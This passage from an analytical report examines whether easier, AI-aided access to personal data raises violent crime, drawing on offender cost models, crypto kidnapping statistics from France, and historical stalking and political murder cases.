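A crew that accepts such terms may not have weighed the risk properly. In a study by Lee and McCrary, cited by Acquisti and Tucker, young offenders' expected time in detention rose by roughly 230% when they reached the age at which adult penalties apply, but their probability of offending fell by only 2%. If offenders give so little weight to later punishment, the *P* they act on is much smaller than the real one, and savings on the search matter more.

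Offenders may also overrate their information. Herley (2012) considers an attacker who thinks viable targets are ten times as common as they are, that successes pay five times as much as they do, and that he can tell viable from non-viable targets 99% of the time, when he is right 90% of the time. Herley calculates that this attacker would earn almost 7,000 times less than he expected. He concludes that overoptimistic attackers lose out, which is reassuring for attacks that only waste the attacker's time.

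Violence could increase even if cheap searching made no robber richer. A robber who believes that *q·s* is 0.3 when it is really 0.03 would attack someone thought to have $200,000 and lose about $44,000 on average. He may then give up or go to prison, but he has already hurt somebody, and another beginner may make the same mistake. A long and fluent AI profile of the wrong person could make this mistake more likely by raising a robber's confidence without raising his accuracy.

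### More victims or different ones?

The cost model shows which attacks would be profitable but not how many will happen. A crew that can carry out only one robbery a month may use a better list to choose richer victims without committing more robberies. Criminologists call this displacement, in which offenders respond to a change in opportunities by switching to other victims, places, times, methods or crimes.

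Most research on displacement looks at what happens when someone makes a crime harder. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 100 evaluations of prevention projects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary, *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators found displacement in 26% of the 572 instances in which they looked for it, and the opposite, benefits spreading beyond the project, in 27%. Offenders switched to other targets in 26 of 80 instances (33%). When crime moved to other places, it usually offset only part of the gain. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was uncommon in projects covering larger areas.

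These findings suggest that removing a source of personal data will not simply move all the attacks it made possible to other victims. But the Center expects people who offend for money to look for other targets with similar rewards, and professionals to try harder than opportunists. It also warns that evaluators can miss displacement into crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The organised robbers who would gain most from aggregated data are therefore among the most likely to adapt. Some might give up violence if AI makes extortion by message more profitable than a robbery that could put them in prison.

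Acquisti and Tucker studied a closer parallel to easier searching. In December 2008, a newspaper in Memphis, Tennessee, published a searchable online list of people with handgun permits, giving their names and postcodes but not their street addresses. The list was already public, but the researchers needed more than three months to get it from the state. Hardly anyone looked at the online version until a dispute about it in February 2009, when it received almost 590,000 page views in a month.

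The researchers compared burglaries in 54 postcode areas in the 15 weeks before and the 15 weeks after the publicity. Relative to areas with a middling number of permits, burglaries fell in areas with many, by an estimated 18% in those with the most. They rose in areas with few permits. Assaults and shootings did not change significantly. It looks as though burglars used the list to avoid armed householders and went elsewhere, although nobody knows whether any burglar consulted it.

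*Does the disclosure of gun ownership affect crime?* (2019) examines the sudden release of the names and addresses of all handgun permit holders in two New York counties and, by contrast, finds little evidence that it deterred crime against them or their neighbours. The New York data was more precise, so if burglars use such lists, the effect should have been clearer there. Together, the two studies only weakly support the idea that easier access to personal data changes whom burglars choose, and neither shows a rise in violence.

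### When the offender does not want money

The cost model does not fit stalkers or attackers with a political or personal grievance well, though they include some of the people for whom a search might matter most. Herley limits his analysis to attackers who want money, as do Carlini and colleagues, and Heiding and colleagues say that ideological attacks are hard to model financially.

One can adapt the formula by replacing *L* with the value the offender places on reaching this particular person. He usually knows who the victim is, so *q* is close to 1. Prison may not deter him, and some attackers expect to die, so *P* may be close to zero. If the victim has moved away, *F* could then be the largest remaining cost. But someone obsessed with one person might pay $2,000 as readily as $5. Whether a search can find the address at all matters more to him than the price, which mainly affects people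 who are poorer or less determined.

The time a search takes may also matter. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders driven by emotion are less likely than those who want money to switch targets when their situation changes. A former partner who cannot find the victim's new address may therefore not attack anyone else, and if the search takes months, his anger may fade before he finds it. An AI agent that finds the address in minutes removes that delay.

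## What do attacks on cryptocurrency holders show?

Attacks on cryptocurrency holders are a good place to look for evidence of whether better information about people leads to more violence, because the robbers want money and their victims' wealth is usually hidden.

### How robbers found their victims up to 2023

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first comprehensive study of these crimes, *Investigating Wrench Attacks*. They started from a list of news reports that the cryptocurrency specialist Jameson Lopp maintains, added a few incidents found through an online forum, and removed those that did not involve force or threats against an owner. This left 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023. They also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. They searched about 110 million posts on underground forums and found no reports of such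 attacks.

Burglary was the main crime in 38 of the 105 news cases, kidnapping in 24, robbery in 23 and murder in six. Counted by victim, the offender was a stranger 104 times (about 90%) and someone the victim knew 11 times. But in the interviews, five of the 11 attacks involved relatives, friends or business partners, and victims had reported only two of the 11 to the police. News reports probably overstate the share of strangers, because newspapers are more likely to cover a violent attack by strangers than a threat from someone the victim knows, but there are too few interviews to show by how much.

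Many of the strangers could find a target without a database. In 25 news cases, the attack arose from an in-person trade, where people meet to exchange cryptocurrency for cash or other coins. Someone who agrees to such a meeting reveals that they own cryptocurrency and where they will be. In another 27 cases, the victims worked in the industry or were public figures in it. One interviewee made a Bitcoin payment by phone in a pub. The offender saw the balance on the screen, stabbed the interviewee and took the phone.

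The news reports contained too little information about how offenders chose the other victims. At least 42 of the 105 attacks remain unexplained after excluding the trades, the public figures and the 11 victims who knew their attacker. Leaked data could account for some of these, and Ordekian and colleagues recommend that future research look for a connection with data breaches. They also quote a forum user who in 2014 called the idea of armed burglary for Bitcoin absurd, because the burglar would not know which house to break into.

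### Three counts for the first half of 2026

CertiK counted 52 attacks worldwide between January and June 2026. Chainalysis, which analyses public ledgers, counted 46 for the same period, and The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) gives its figure for France. *Crypto-kidnappings : la France annonce une contre-attaque plus ambitieuse* (Bayard, 2026) reports that the French interior minister announced 77 incidents in France alone over those six months.

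| Source | Worldwide | France | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 52 | 33 | Public incidents that the company could verify |
| Chainalysis | 46 | 30 | Publicly known incidents |
| French Interior Ministry | – | 77 | Kidnappings, confinements, extortion and attempts known to the authorities |

The ministry's figure is higher mainly because police hear of many attacks that never become public. If the authorities know of every French case on the companies' lists, each list includes only about two fifths of the cases known to the authorities. All three counts miss victims who tell nobody. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* points out that some victims cannot safely report the attack because the robbers took undeclared or illegal money.

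The size of the French increase is less clear. The minister compared the 77 incidents with 45 in 2025. CertiK takes the 45 to cover the first half of that year, while Bayard takes it to cover the whole year. Bayard is probably right. The authorities had counted 135 attacks since 2023, and if that total includes the 77, subtracting the 45 as well leaves only 13 for the rest of the period. Thirteen attacks could plausibly cover 2023 and 2024, but are unlikely to cover the second half of 2025 too. On Bayard's reading, the monthly rate more than tripled.

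In September, *Crypto : la France neutralise un réseau criminel spécialisé dans le kidnapping* (Bayard, 2026) reported that the national organised-crime prosecutors had recorded more than 70 kidnappings and confinements in the first eight months of the year. This newest national figure seems lower than the ministry's, but the prosecutors may have left out attempts and other forms of extortion that the ministry included. The difference between the two totals therefore cannot show whether attacks slowed over the summer.

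CertiK recorded a fall in attacks worldwide from 35 in the first quarter to 17 in the second. It also cites a judicial police count of 41 incidents in France in the first quarter. If the ministry counts incidents the same way, 36 of its 77 fell in the second quarter, a much smaller drop from 41. Part of the slowdown in CertiK's figures may therefore come from cases that had not yet become public.

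### Money demanded and money taken

A kidnapping in Malaysia in April 2026 shows why the financial totals differ even more. According to CertiK, the kidnappers demanded 10 million USDT, a digital token worth about a dollar, and the family reportedly paid 3 million. The authorities later recovered 2.46 million, leaving a loss of 0.54 million. The recorded cost of the crime can therefore vary almost twentyfold, depending on which amount a researcher uses.

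CertiK's total for the first half of 2026 is $124.1 million, nearly twelve times its figure for the same months of 2025. CertiK calls this "recorded exposure" because it includes ransom demands and frozen funds as well as money the attackers received. Chainalysis estimates, according to The Block, that attackers took more than $30 million in the first half of 2026, and that adding demands, blocked transfers and recovered funds brings the total to $107 million. For all of 2025, the corresponding figures were $58 million and $180 million.

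Attackers were therefore taking money at roughly the same rate as in 2025, although attacks in France had become far more frequent. The totals also depend heavily on a few victims. CertiK describes one attack in Britain in which the victim gave up about $24 million. If Chainalysis included that attack, it accounts for most of the $30 million. By contrast, Cedar News' *Explosion des "crypto-rapts"* (2026) reports that robbers around Toulouse took a total of €68,000 between January and November.

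### The French tax official and other leaks

The case of the French tax official accused of selling people's details to criminals seems to be the most direct link between personal data and these attacks. According to The Block, the alleged thefts took place in 2024, and the files contained names, addresses, phone numbers, tax records and cryptocurrency holdings.

CryptoSlate's *Insiders sell government crypto database to violent home invaders* reports that she also compiled files on prison guards, a judge and a billionaire, and that criminals paid €800 for an attack on a prison officer at home. Asianet Newsable's *France emerges as global epicenter for crypto kidnappings* says that prosecutors have charged her, which is not a finding of guilt. None of these accounts identifies a cryptocurrency holder whom robbers attacked using her files.

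A court has, however, convicted two tax employees in what appears to be a separate case. Hesse (2026) reports in *Deux agents des impôts condamnés pour avoir fourni des adresses* that they supplied addresses to the DZ Mafia, a French criminal organisation. Without the employees' knowledge, criminals used the addresses to assault prison staff or set fire to their homes. The conviction establishes that criminals have used addresses from French tax employees for violence, but not that robbers found cryptocurrency holders in this way.

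Private companies have also lost relevant data. In January 2026 Waltio, which helps people report cryptocurrency for tax, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Its customers have enough cryptocurrency activity to need help with their taxes, so even a list of their names alone would be useful to a robber. Ledger, whose devices store the keys to people's cryptocurrency, had data exposed through a payment company in the same month. It was Ledger's third major data incident since 2020, according to Asianet Newsable.

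Insiders at exchanges have leaked customer data. In 2025 the American exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers abroad to copy customer data, including home addresses and account balances. CertiK describes a similar incident at Kraken, another exchange, where support staff recorded screens showing client data and someone then tried to extort the company. Records like Coinbase's are especially dangerous because they include individual balances that a public ledger does not show.

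### Organisers and recruits

In many of the French cases, some people choose the victim and others go to the house. CertiK describes three layers: organisers who obtain the data and launder the money, local coordinators who find vehicles and recruits, and young men who carry out the attack, often for a fixed fee and sometimes under threat themselves. Bayard reports that some organisers are abroad and recruit through social networks and messaging services such as Telegram.

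One investigation shows in detail how this may work. On 10 March 2026, a cryptocurrency holder south of Paris surprised two masked people who were trying to force his door with explosives. They fled, and six hours later police stopped their car hundreds of kilometres away in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, with two teenagers and an adult inside. Bayard writes that investigators connected the three to another attack and then traced the orders to three prisoners, who allegedly directed operations from their cells with help from a woman outside. Police detained all four alleged organisers, but the case has not come to trial.

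Other crews seem to have travelled far too. In February 2026, robbers who were reportedly looking for the head of the exchange Binance's French business broke into a home near Paris, and police arrested the suspects at a railway station in Lyon. In January, five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes near Le Mans to get an access code. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reports that police detained seven suspects in November, one of them from the surrounding department.

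Burglars usually offend near places they know, so a crew that crosses the country to reach one particular house almost certainly got the address from someone else. That person might be an insider, a data seller or a neighbour. Such travel is therefore evidence that information guides these attacks, but not that the information comes from a leak.

### Did leaked data cause the French wave?

Chainalysis considers the theft of French tax records the most likely cause of the recent attacks. According to The Block, Chainalysis argues that attacks accelerated after January 2026, when the authorities made the tax case public and Waltio disclosed its breach. Chainalysis counted 19 French attacks in 2025 and 30 in the first half of 2026. It also notes that attacks have spread from Paris to other cities and to small communes that had never recorded one.

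The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A robber can use stolen data as soon as he gets it, even if nobody has announced the theft. If the official sold her files in 2024, their use should have begun well before 2026, and the announcement gave robbers at most the idea. The attack near Le Mans took place on 8 January, so its planning probably began before much of the publicity. Later leaks cannot explain the rise. RTL's *Jusqu'à 5.000 euros de réparation ?* (2026) reports on a cyberattack that exposed tax data on about 700,000 people and businesses, but the breach came to light in August, after the half-year in question.

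Chainalysis also interprets the 93% share of local residents, rather than tourists, among French victims as a sign of planning. This is weak evidence that attackers used leaked data, since most people in France live there, and robbers with a tip from a friend would also attack residents.

France's visible cryptocurrency industry may also explain why attackers chose certain victims, but not why the number of attacks rose. CertiK mentions the industry's exchanges, founders and frequent events, and several victims had public ties to it. In January 2025, for instance, kidnappers seized a co-founder of Ledger, whose role they could have learned without stolen data. But the industry was already visible before the attacks multiplied, and the United States, which has a much larger one, had only four of the 52 attacks CertiK counted.

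High prices make every holder a more attractive target. Ordekian and colleagues found that news reports of attacks peaked in 2018, just after a record Bitcoin price, and again in 2021, near the next record. Cointelegraph's *Bitcoin wrench attacks on track to double its worst year* reports that Chainalysis partly blamed price rises for the attacks of 2025. But prices are the same everywhere, so they cannot explain why CertiK's count of attacks rose from 10 to 33 in France and fell from 13 to 6 in Asia between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

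Imitation could explain such a concentration. Successful robberies make news, organisers learn that the method works, and recruits are available through the same messaging channels. The attacks continued after Moroccan police arrested a suspected organiser in June 2025, and CertiK concludes that several groups may be involved. Imitation would also explain clumsy attacks by beginners. This explanation is difficult to test, because leaked data that many groups can buy would produce much the same pattern.

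Increased press coverage probably explains only a small part of the rise. If journalists had begun to cover more cases, the share of police-recorded attacks that became publicly known should have grown, but it hardly changed. Chainalysis's count for France was 42% of the ministry's in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. This comparison does not rule out that victims have become more willing to go to the police, which would raise both counts.

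Leaked data is a plausible contributor to these attacks, but nobody has published the comparison that would show how much it matters. Investigators would need to compare the share of victims who appear in a leaked file with the share of similar people who were not attacked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file covers 2% of French cryptocurrency holders. Chance alone would put one or two of 77 victims in it. Finding 20 there would be strong evidence, provided that the people in the file were not much richer or better known than other holders. Police could make this comparison with the Waltio list and the official's search history, since they know both the victims and the files.

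This evidence does not justify CertiK's confidence that data-driven targeting is the most important shift in attackers' methods. CertiK lists many kinds of records that attackers can combine, but acknowledges that its data does not show how often they use information from insiders.

### Why do more attempts fail?

Attacks have become less likely to succeed, although a robber with an accurate list should succeed more often. According to The Block, Chainalysis found that 67% of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% (about 12 of 46) in the first half of 2026. In the older news cases that Ordekian and colleagues collected, attackers succeeded in 70 of the 99 with a known outcome (71%).

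Chainalysis attributes the fall to France, where many less selective attacks have replaced the carefully researched ones of earlier years. This does not fit well with its view that detailed tax files are driving the wave of attacks, because files that list each person's holdings should make attacks more selective. Both could be true if most crews are working from poorer data, such as a customer list without balances, or if inexperienced recruits fail even when the organiser has chosen the target well.

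Some attackers had bad information. The robbers targeting the Binance executive reportedly entered the wrong home first. CryptoSlate's *Crypto investor hunted down in France home invasion* describes this as a sign of reconnaissance, but the robbers could equally have had an imprecise address and never watched the building. In September 2026, attackers held a family near Lens for ransom. *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that their target was a former cryptocurrency professional, so they may have relied on an old job title.

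Ordekian and colleagues found that attackers often presume that anyone connected with the cryptocurrency industry is rich. Some of the people they interviewed felt safe because they owned little, but owning little protects them only if the attacker knows it. Someone who uses AI to infer wealth from a person's employer could make the same mistake with less effort.

The success rate may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to information, and the figures don't show which causes were responsible. Victims may resist more or keep less money within reach, and police may arrive sooner. Journalists are now looking for failed attempts and may report more of them, which would lower the recorded success rate even if nothing else had changed.

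In the cost model, the success rate is roughly *q·s*, the chance that the victim has the money and that the attacker can extract it. A fall from 67% to 26% would make the smallest amount worth stealing about 2.6 times as large if costs stayed the same. Attacks became more common anyway, which suggests that organisers risk little by sending others, or that they overrate their chances. Even when an attack fails, robbers may have tied up a family and threatened them for a password they did not have.

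### Relatives as victims

Attackers increasingly go after proxy victims, the relatives or associates of the person who holds the money. According to The Block, Chainalysis found that the share of cases with proxy victims rose from almost none in 2021 to 25–30% by early 2026, and to more than 40% in France. In 2025, masked men tried to drag a cryptocurrency entrepreneur's daughter into a van in Paris. *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* (Garcia, 2026) describes another case, in which police arrested five people on suspicion of dousing an influencer's father with petrol.

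People don't have to own cryptocurrency to become targets of these attacks. Attackers held a magistrate and her 67-year-old mother for about 30 hours before police found them injured in a garage. Asianet Newsable reports that the magistrate's partner has a senior position at a cryptocurrency company.

CertiK suggests that a cryptocurrency holder's relatives are often easier to find than the holder and have more predictable routines and less security. An attacker who takes a relative captive can also leave the holder free to arrange a payment. For this kind of crime, records of family ties are as useful as records of wealth. A holder who keeps their own address secret gains little if their parents' address is easy to find, and the parents may not know they are at risk.

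Proxy victims might also be increasing because the main targets are better protected. Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026) describes well-known speakers with bodyguards at a conference in Las Vegas, and exchanges that protect their executives. If guards make an executive hard to reach, an attacker may choose the executive's father. No study has tested whether this is happening.

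### Delays and shared control

Ordekian and colleagues think that robbers favour cryptocurrency partly because it is difficult to force someone to make a large bank payment. Several safeguards are meant to make cryptocurrency transfers similarly difficult to force. One is a withdrawal delay, which holds a transfer for a set time, during which the owner can cancel it. Exchanges can apply a delay to the money they hold, and people who keep their own keys can use a time lock, a software rule that prevents a transfer until a set time has passed.

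The best evidence for transfer delays comes from two cases in the news reports. In both, attackers forced the victim to start a transfer, but the exchange held it for 24 hours and the victim had it stopped in time to save the money. Two cases do not show how often delays work or whether they discourage attacks, since robbers who turned away from a protected victim would leave no record.

With shared control, several people or devices must approve a transfer, for example any two of three. CertiK recommends that the approvers live in different places, so that the person under threat cannot move everything alone. It also suggests limits on the size of each transfer and an emergency freeze that someone else can trigger. Ordekian and colleagues warn, however, that shared control is harder to set up and can make owners more likely to lose access to their money. The other approvers may also become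 proxy victims if attackers learn who they are.

A serious objection to delays is that they may prolong the attack. The robbers near Le Mans stayed for 40 minutes. If the money had needed 24 hours to move, they might have left, kept the family for a day, or disbelieved the delay and used more violence. The Malaysian kidnappers held their victim for four days, so some groups can wait.

Waiting increases the attackers' risk. Suppose police have a 5% chance (an invented figure) of discovering a hostage-taking in any given hour. The chance of discovery is then about 3% over 40 minutes but 71% over 24 hours. A gang also needs guards and a safe place for that long, which many crews of young recruits lack. But the delay helps the victim only if the robbers consider these risks before they arrive, or leave once they learn of the delay.

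Whether delays reduce violence may therefore depend on how many people use them. If delays are rare, a robber will expect an instant transfer and discover the delay only once he is in the house. If most large holdings have one, he will expect it, and fewer robberies will seem worthwhile. The first people to adopt delays would then face more risk and get less protection than later holders. A delay longer than most gangs can wait, with someone elsewhere who can cancel the transfer, seems safer than one the victim alone controls. No study has compared injuries in attacks with and without a delay.

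Tracing and freezing stolen money avoids the objection, because it can happen after the victim is free. The Malaysian recovery shows it can work. In France, a police cyber unit now has the job of tracing and freezing what robbers take. According to The Block, some attackers send the money straight to an exchange, which can freeze it. Others pass it through services that hide its path. The launderers in the $24 million British case allegedly converted it into Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to conceal payments.

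### Alerts and arrests

France also has an alert scheme that gives people in the industry who may be at risk a dedicated emergency contact with the police, in addition to the ordinary emergency number. Bayard reports that 724 people had registered by mid-2026, up 11%. A recent victim in the Somme, in northern France, used the emergency number, and police arrested the attackers within hours.

An alert works only if somebody is free to send it. CertiK notes that attackers may take phones and separate family members, so a relative or neighbour who knows what to do may be more useful than the holder's own phone. The scheme also creates a new list of people the authorities consider likely targets, which needs unusually strict protection in a country where prosecutors accuse a tax official of selling such information. One successful response does not show that the scheme reduces attacks, and the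 scheme does not help relatives unless they can register or the police know who they are.

Authorities have made about 200 arrests. The Block reports that 88 people face formal charges and 75 were in pretrial detention by the middle of 2026. CertiK says several dozen of those arrested were minors. CertiK also lists police pressure, changes in security and slow reporting as possible reasons for the lower counts in May and June, but the data cannot show which mattered most.

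Some arrests come long after the crime. Police detained the suspects in the Le Mans case more than ten months after the attack. *Crypto : un homme interpellé pour un home jacking à 900 000 euros* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports a November arrest for a March robbery in which a couple in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris, lost about €900,000. A teenager who accepts a fee through a messaging app may not think that far ahead, and an organiser can replace him with another. Arresting organisers should prevent more attacks, but they are harder to reach when they live abroad. If the accusations against the three prisoners are true, some organisers can continue organising attacks from prison.

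## What do cases outside cryptocurrency show?

Stalkers and people with a grievance usually start with a name, so their crimes show better than cryptocurrency robberies how much a single address helps an attacker. In four American cases, courts and journalists traced how the attacker found the victim. These cases became well known partly because the attacker had looked someone up, so they are not typical of stalking or political violence.

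### Rebecca Schaeffer, 1989

Robert Bardo, aged 19, had been fixated on the actress Rebecca Schaeffer for years when he shot her at the door of her apartment building in Los Angeles on 18 July 1989. He had earlier gone to a film studio with flowers and a teddy bear and insisted on seeing her, and a security guard drove him back to his hotel (Goffard, 2024, *A young actress, an obsessed stalker and a Hollywood murder*).

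Bardo still needed Schaeffer's home address. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Records Led Suspect to Actress-Victim* reports that he went to a detective agency in Tucson, Arizona, six weeks before the killing. He showed the staff a signed publicity photograph and said that Schaeffer was an old friend and he wanted to send her a gift. The newspaper's *Accused Slayer of Actress Is Ordered to Stand Trial* reports that the agency's manager later gave a similar account in court. For $250, the agency had a contact in California look Schaeffer up, and the address came from the state's driver's licence records.

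Anyone could get such a record at a California licensing office for as little as $1 by filling in a form and giving a reason. The public made more than 16 million requests for driver and vehicle information in a year. Staff turned away people who gave a bad reason, but officials conceded that applicants could lie. Bardo paid up to 250 times the official fee for a public record, perhaps because he lived in another state and did not know how to get it himself. Even with the record, he may not have known which building was hers, because neighbours said he showed them her photograph and asked where she lived.

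Bardo would probably not have reached Schaeffer that summer without her address, because the studio had already turned him away. California later restricted access to the licence records. A detective on the case pointed out that voter and tax records could also lead to a person's home, so restricting the licence records earlier might only have delayed Bardo.

Schaeffer's address may also have determined whom Bardo killed. Goffard reports that Bardo had tried to find two young pop singers and a girl famous for writing to the Soviet premier, and that Schaeffer was the one he could find. Bardo seems to have had several possible victims, although stalkers are often thought to pursue one person whatever the obstacles. He seems to resemble the attackers in the Secret Service's research who could switch from one famous target to another.

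### Amy Boyer, 1999

Ten years later, Liam Youens paid an online investigation service to search for the birth date, Social Security number, workplace and home address of Amy Boyer, who also lived in New Hampshire. Over six weeks, he spent $204 in total, after a refund for one search that failed. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2002) set out these undisputed facts in a lawsuit that Boyer's mother brought against the service.

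Boyer's workplace was the hardest detail to find. The service's first attempt failed, and a subcontractor eventually got the answer by telephoning Boyer and lying about her own identity and her reason for calling. On 15 October, five weeks after the service passed on the result, Youens drove to the workplace, shot Boyer as she left, and then killed himself.

EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case* describes Youens as having used the service to locate and kill Boyer, but the court's chronology shows that he had her home address before the service gave him anything useful. The first search returned the birth dates of several other women named Amy Boyer, so Youens gave the service her address and had it search again. More than five weeks later he paid for a home address, possibly to check that she still lived there.

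Youens could probably have attacked Boyer without the service, because he could have waited outside her home or followed her to work. The information he bought determined where the attack took place, and it may have made the attack easier by giving him a place that she would leave at a fairly predictable time.

Bardo and Youens both relied on people who could have refused to help them. A human seller is a possible safeguard that is lost when a machine does the search, but the sellers protected neither victim. The Tucson agency contacted the police only after Schaeffer was dead. Youens had a website where he wrote about stalking and killing Boyer, but the court record does not establish whether the sellers could have found it with a search engine. New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that such sellers can be liable for the harm that follows.

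### Esther Salas's family, 2020

In July 2020, the lawyer Roy Den Hollander went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, intending to kill her. He killed her son Daniel and critically wounded her husband. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2025) states that Den Hollander had researched her home address online.

The attacker had collected much more than Salas's address. In CBS News' *Federal judges call for increased security after threats jump 400%*, she says that he knew her routes to work, the family's church, and her son's school and baseball games, all from open sources. This is clearly aggregated data about one person, but an attack at her front door required only her address and a time when someone would answer. The rest might have given him other places to attack, or might only show how much effort he was willing to make.

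Salas worked in a guarded courthouse, so Den Hollander avoided much of her protection by finding her home. Without her address, he might have managed to follow her there, but he would have risked being noticed, so her family would probably have been safer.

It is less clear that hiding Salas's address would have prevented a killing altogether. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports that authorities believed the attacker had shot another lawyer dead in California a few days earlier. When police found his body, he reportedly had a document with information about a dozen female judges, including Salas. He might have gone to another judge's house instead. Protecting only the judge who knows she is in danger would leave the others exposed, which may be why New Jersey's later law covers judges, prosecutors and police officers as groups.

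### Minnesota legislators, 2025

In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, shot the Minnesota state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at their home. Both survived. He drove to the homes of at least two other lawmakers without attacking anyone there. He then killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House of Representatives, and her husband Mark at their home.

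Notebooks in Boelter's car contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, and one listed 11 people-search sites. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Live* reports that he had written home addresses, spouses' names and numbers of children beside some of the names. Experts told The Record that investigators had never recovered such strong evidence connecting a data broker to the murder of a public official. One of them, who works for a company that protects executives, said the evidence that Boelter had used brokers was overwhelming.

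The notebook is strong evidence that Boelter was interested in these sites, but weaker evidence that he got the victims' addresses from them. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* reports that Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on his official page. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How did shooter find Minnesota lawmakers' homes?* (2025) reports that the Legislature's website had also shown members' home addresses for years. Many legislators chose to publish theirs to prove they lived in their districts.

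Boelter pleaded guilty a year later. According to The Daily Record's *Minn. man pleads guilty to charges in lawmaker shooting case* (2026), he accepted the prosecutors' account, which included weeks of stalking and online research into his victims' addresses. The account does not identify which websites he got the addresses from.

He also did much of his preparation away from a computer. PBS's *Minnesota shooting suspect had a list of dozens of potential Democratic targets* reports that, according to prosecutors, he watched the homes and took notes on the people in them. AP's *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* says he spent months identifying officials to target. Someone willing to do that would not have given up because an address cost a few dollars or took an afternoon to find.

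The attacks would probably have happened without people-search sites, because the victims' addresses were on political and official websites. If nobody had published the addresses, Boelter could still have attacked a legislator at a public event or followed one home, but he could hardly have visited four homes in one night. The published addresses may therefore have affected how many people he endangered more than whether he attacked anyone.

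Boelter pleaded guilty in federal court on 11 June 2026 to two counts of stalking, two of murder and two other firearms offences, according to *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota. In return, prosecutors did not seek the death penalty. He was sentenced on 23 July to consecutive life terms, according to AP's *Killer of Minnesota Democratic lawmaker and husband sentenced to consecutive life terms* (2026), and the plea agreement added 40 years.

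He has pleaded not guilty to similar state charges (MPR News, *Judge sets Nov. 2 state trial date for Hortman assassin*, 2026). The judge has since moved the state trial to 10 May 2027 because the defence needed more time to review the evidence (MPR News, *Vance Boelter's state murder trial delayed until next year*, 2026). A full trial might show where each address came from, which the guilty plea did not settle.

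### How abusers find partners who have left

Domestic abuse cases seldom leave such a detailed record of how the offender found the victim. Much of the evidence comes from organisations that help survivors, including the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV). NNEDV's *Data Brokers* (2022) warns survivors that an abuser who turns up at a new address may have found it through a data broker, even if the survivor suspects spyware. A survivor who blames her phone may replace it while her address remains on sale. The warning does not include an estimate of how often abusers find survivors through data brokers.

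In the largest recent survey, Incogni, a company that sells data removal, worked with the National Organization for Women to ask 10,000 American women about online abuse. Incogni published the results as *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026). SecurityBrief US reports that 7% said they had experienced harassment because their personal information was available online, and 4% reported physical abuse connected to it. If those percentages apply to the whole sample, about 400 women attributed physical abuse to exposed data.

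That would be a serious harm even if the true figure were much lower. But Incogni has a commercial interest in a high number, and the women had to judge the cause themselves, which can be hard, as NNEDV's warning about spyware suggests. More than 40% of the women who had been harassed online said that someone they knew had done it at least once, and some of those people may already have had the address.

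Abusers have other ways to follow a survivor's life, and an abuser who shares children or friends with the survivor may not need a database. In NNEDV's *Glimpse From the Field* (2014), 79% of victim-service programmes reported that abusers monitored survivors' social media accounts, and 74% reported monitoring through text messages. These are shares of programmes that had seen the problem, not shares of survivors, and the questions were about monitoring rather than finding a new home. Still, they fit the US stalking survey in which many victims said the stalker had pressed friends or relatives for their whereabouts.

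Oppenheim (2024) reports in *'It left me afraid for my life'* that a British organisation that helps people obtain protective orders accidentally disclosed an abuse survivor's address to her former partner while she was applying for an order. Leaking one address to a victim's abuser can be more dangerous than leaking millions of addresses to criminals who don't know the people listed.

Open records can harm survivors even if nobody uses them for an attack. NNEDV's *Why Privacy and Confidentiality Matters for Victims of Domestic & Sexual Violence* says that many survivors have avoided buying a home because online property records would show an abuser where they live. Counts of assaults don't include this harm or the people who stay safe only by giving something up to remain hidden.

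### Robbery from lists in Japan

The robberies of older people in Japan resemble the French cryptocurrency attacks more closely. Organisers choose strangers' homes to rob and recruit young people to carry out the robberies through social media advertisements for *yami baito*, or "dark part-time jobs". In the best-known series, in 2022 and early 2023, men held in an immigration detention centre in the Philippines allegedly used a messaging app to direct crews in Japan. In January 2023, robbers beat a 90-year-old woman to death in her home in Komae, western Tokyo.

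The organisers had previously run telephone frauds against older people. Criminals who run such frauds trade lists of potential victims, which may give a name, address and telephone number, and sometimes details of the household or its savings. The lists can come from sales records, earlier frauds, or calls in which someone pretends to be a relative, an official or a survey company and asks how much cash is in the house. During a later series of robberies around Tokyo in 2024, police examined whether people posing as home-repair salesmen had inspected houses beforehand.

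These robberies would probably not have happened in the same form without the lists, because an organiser in Manila cannot spot a promising house himself and a recruit who has never seen the street cannot tell him which one to choose.

Many older people in Japan keep large amounts of cash at home, so a list of ages and addresses alone gives an organiser a reasonable chance of success. A cryptocurrency robber has to find a much rarer kind of household. The telephone calls raise the odds further because the victim may confirm that the money is there, which public records seldom show. None of this needed a language model, though a machine that could converse convincingly by telephone would make the calls cheaper.

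The lists were sometimes too inaccurate for the robberies to be profitable. In Komae, the robbers reportedly left with only a few watches and a ring.

### Does openness cause crime in Sweden?

Sweden seems like a good place to test whether exposed data leads to violence. Its tradition of public access to official records dates from 1766. People can request information about a neighbour's declared income, and commercial websites publish home addresses, birth dates and the names of people who live together. An offender there can get this information for little or no money, while a French criminal might have to buy it from an insider.

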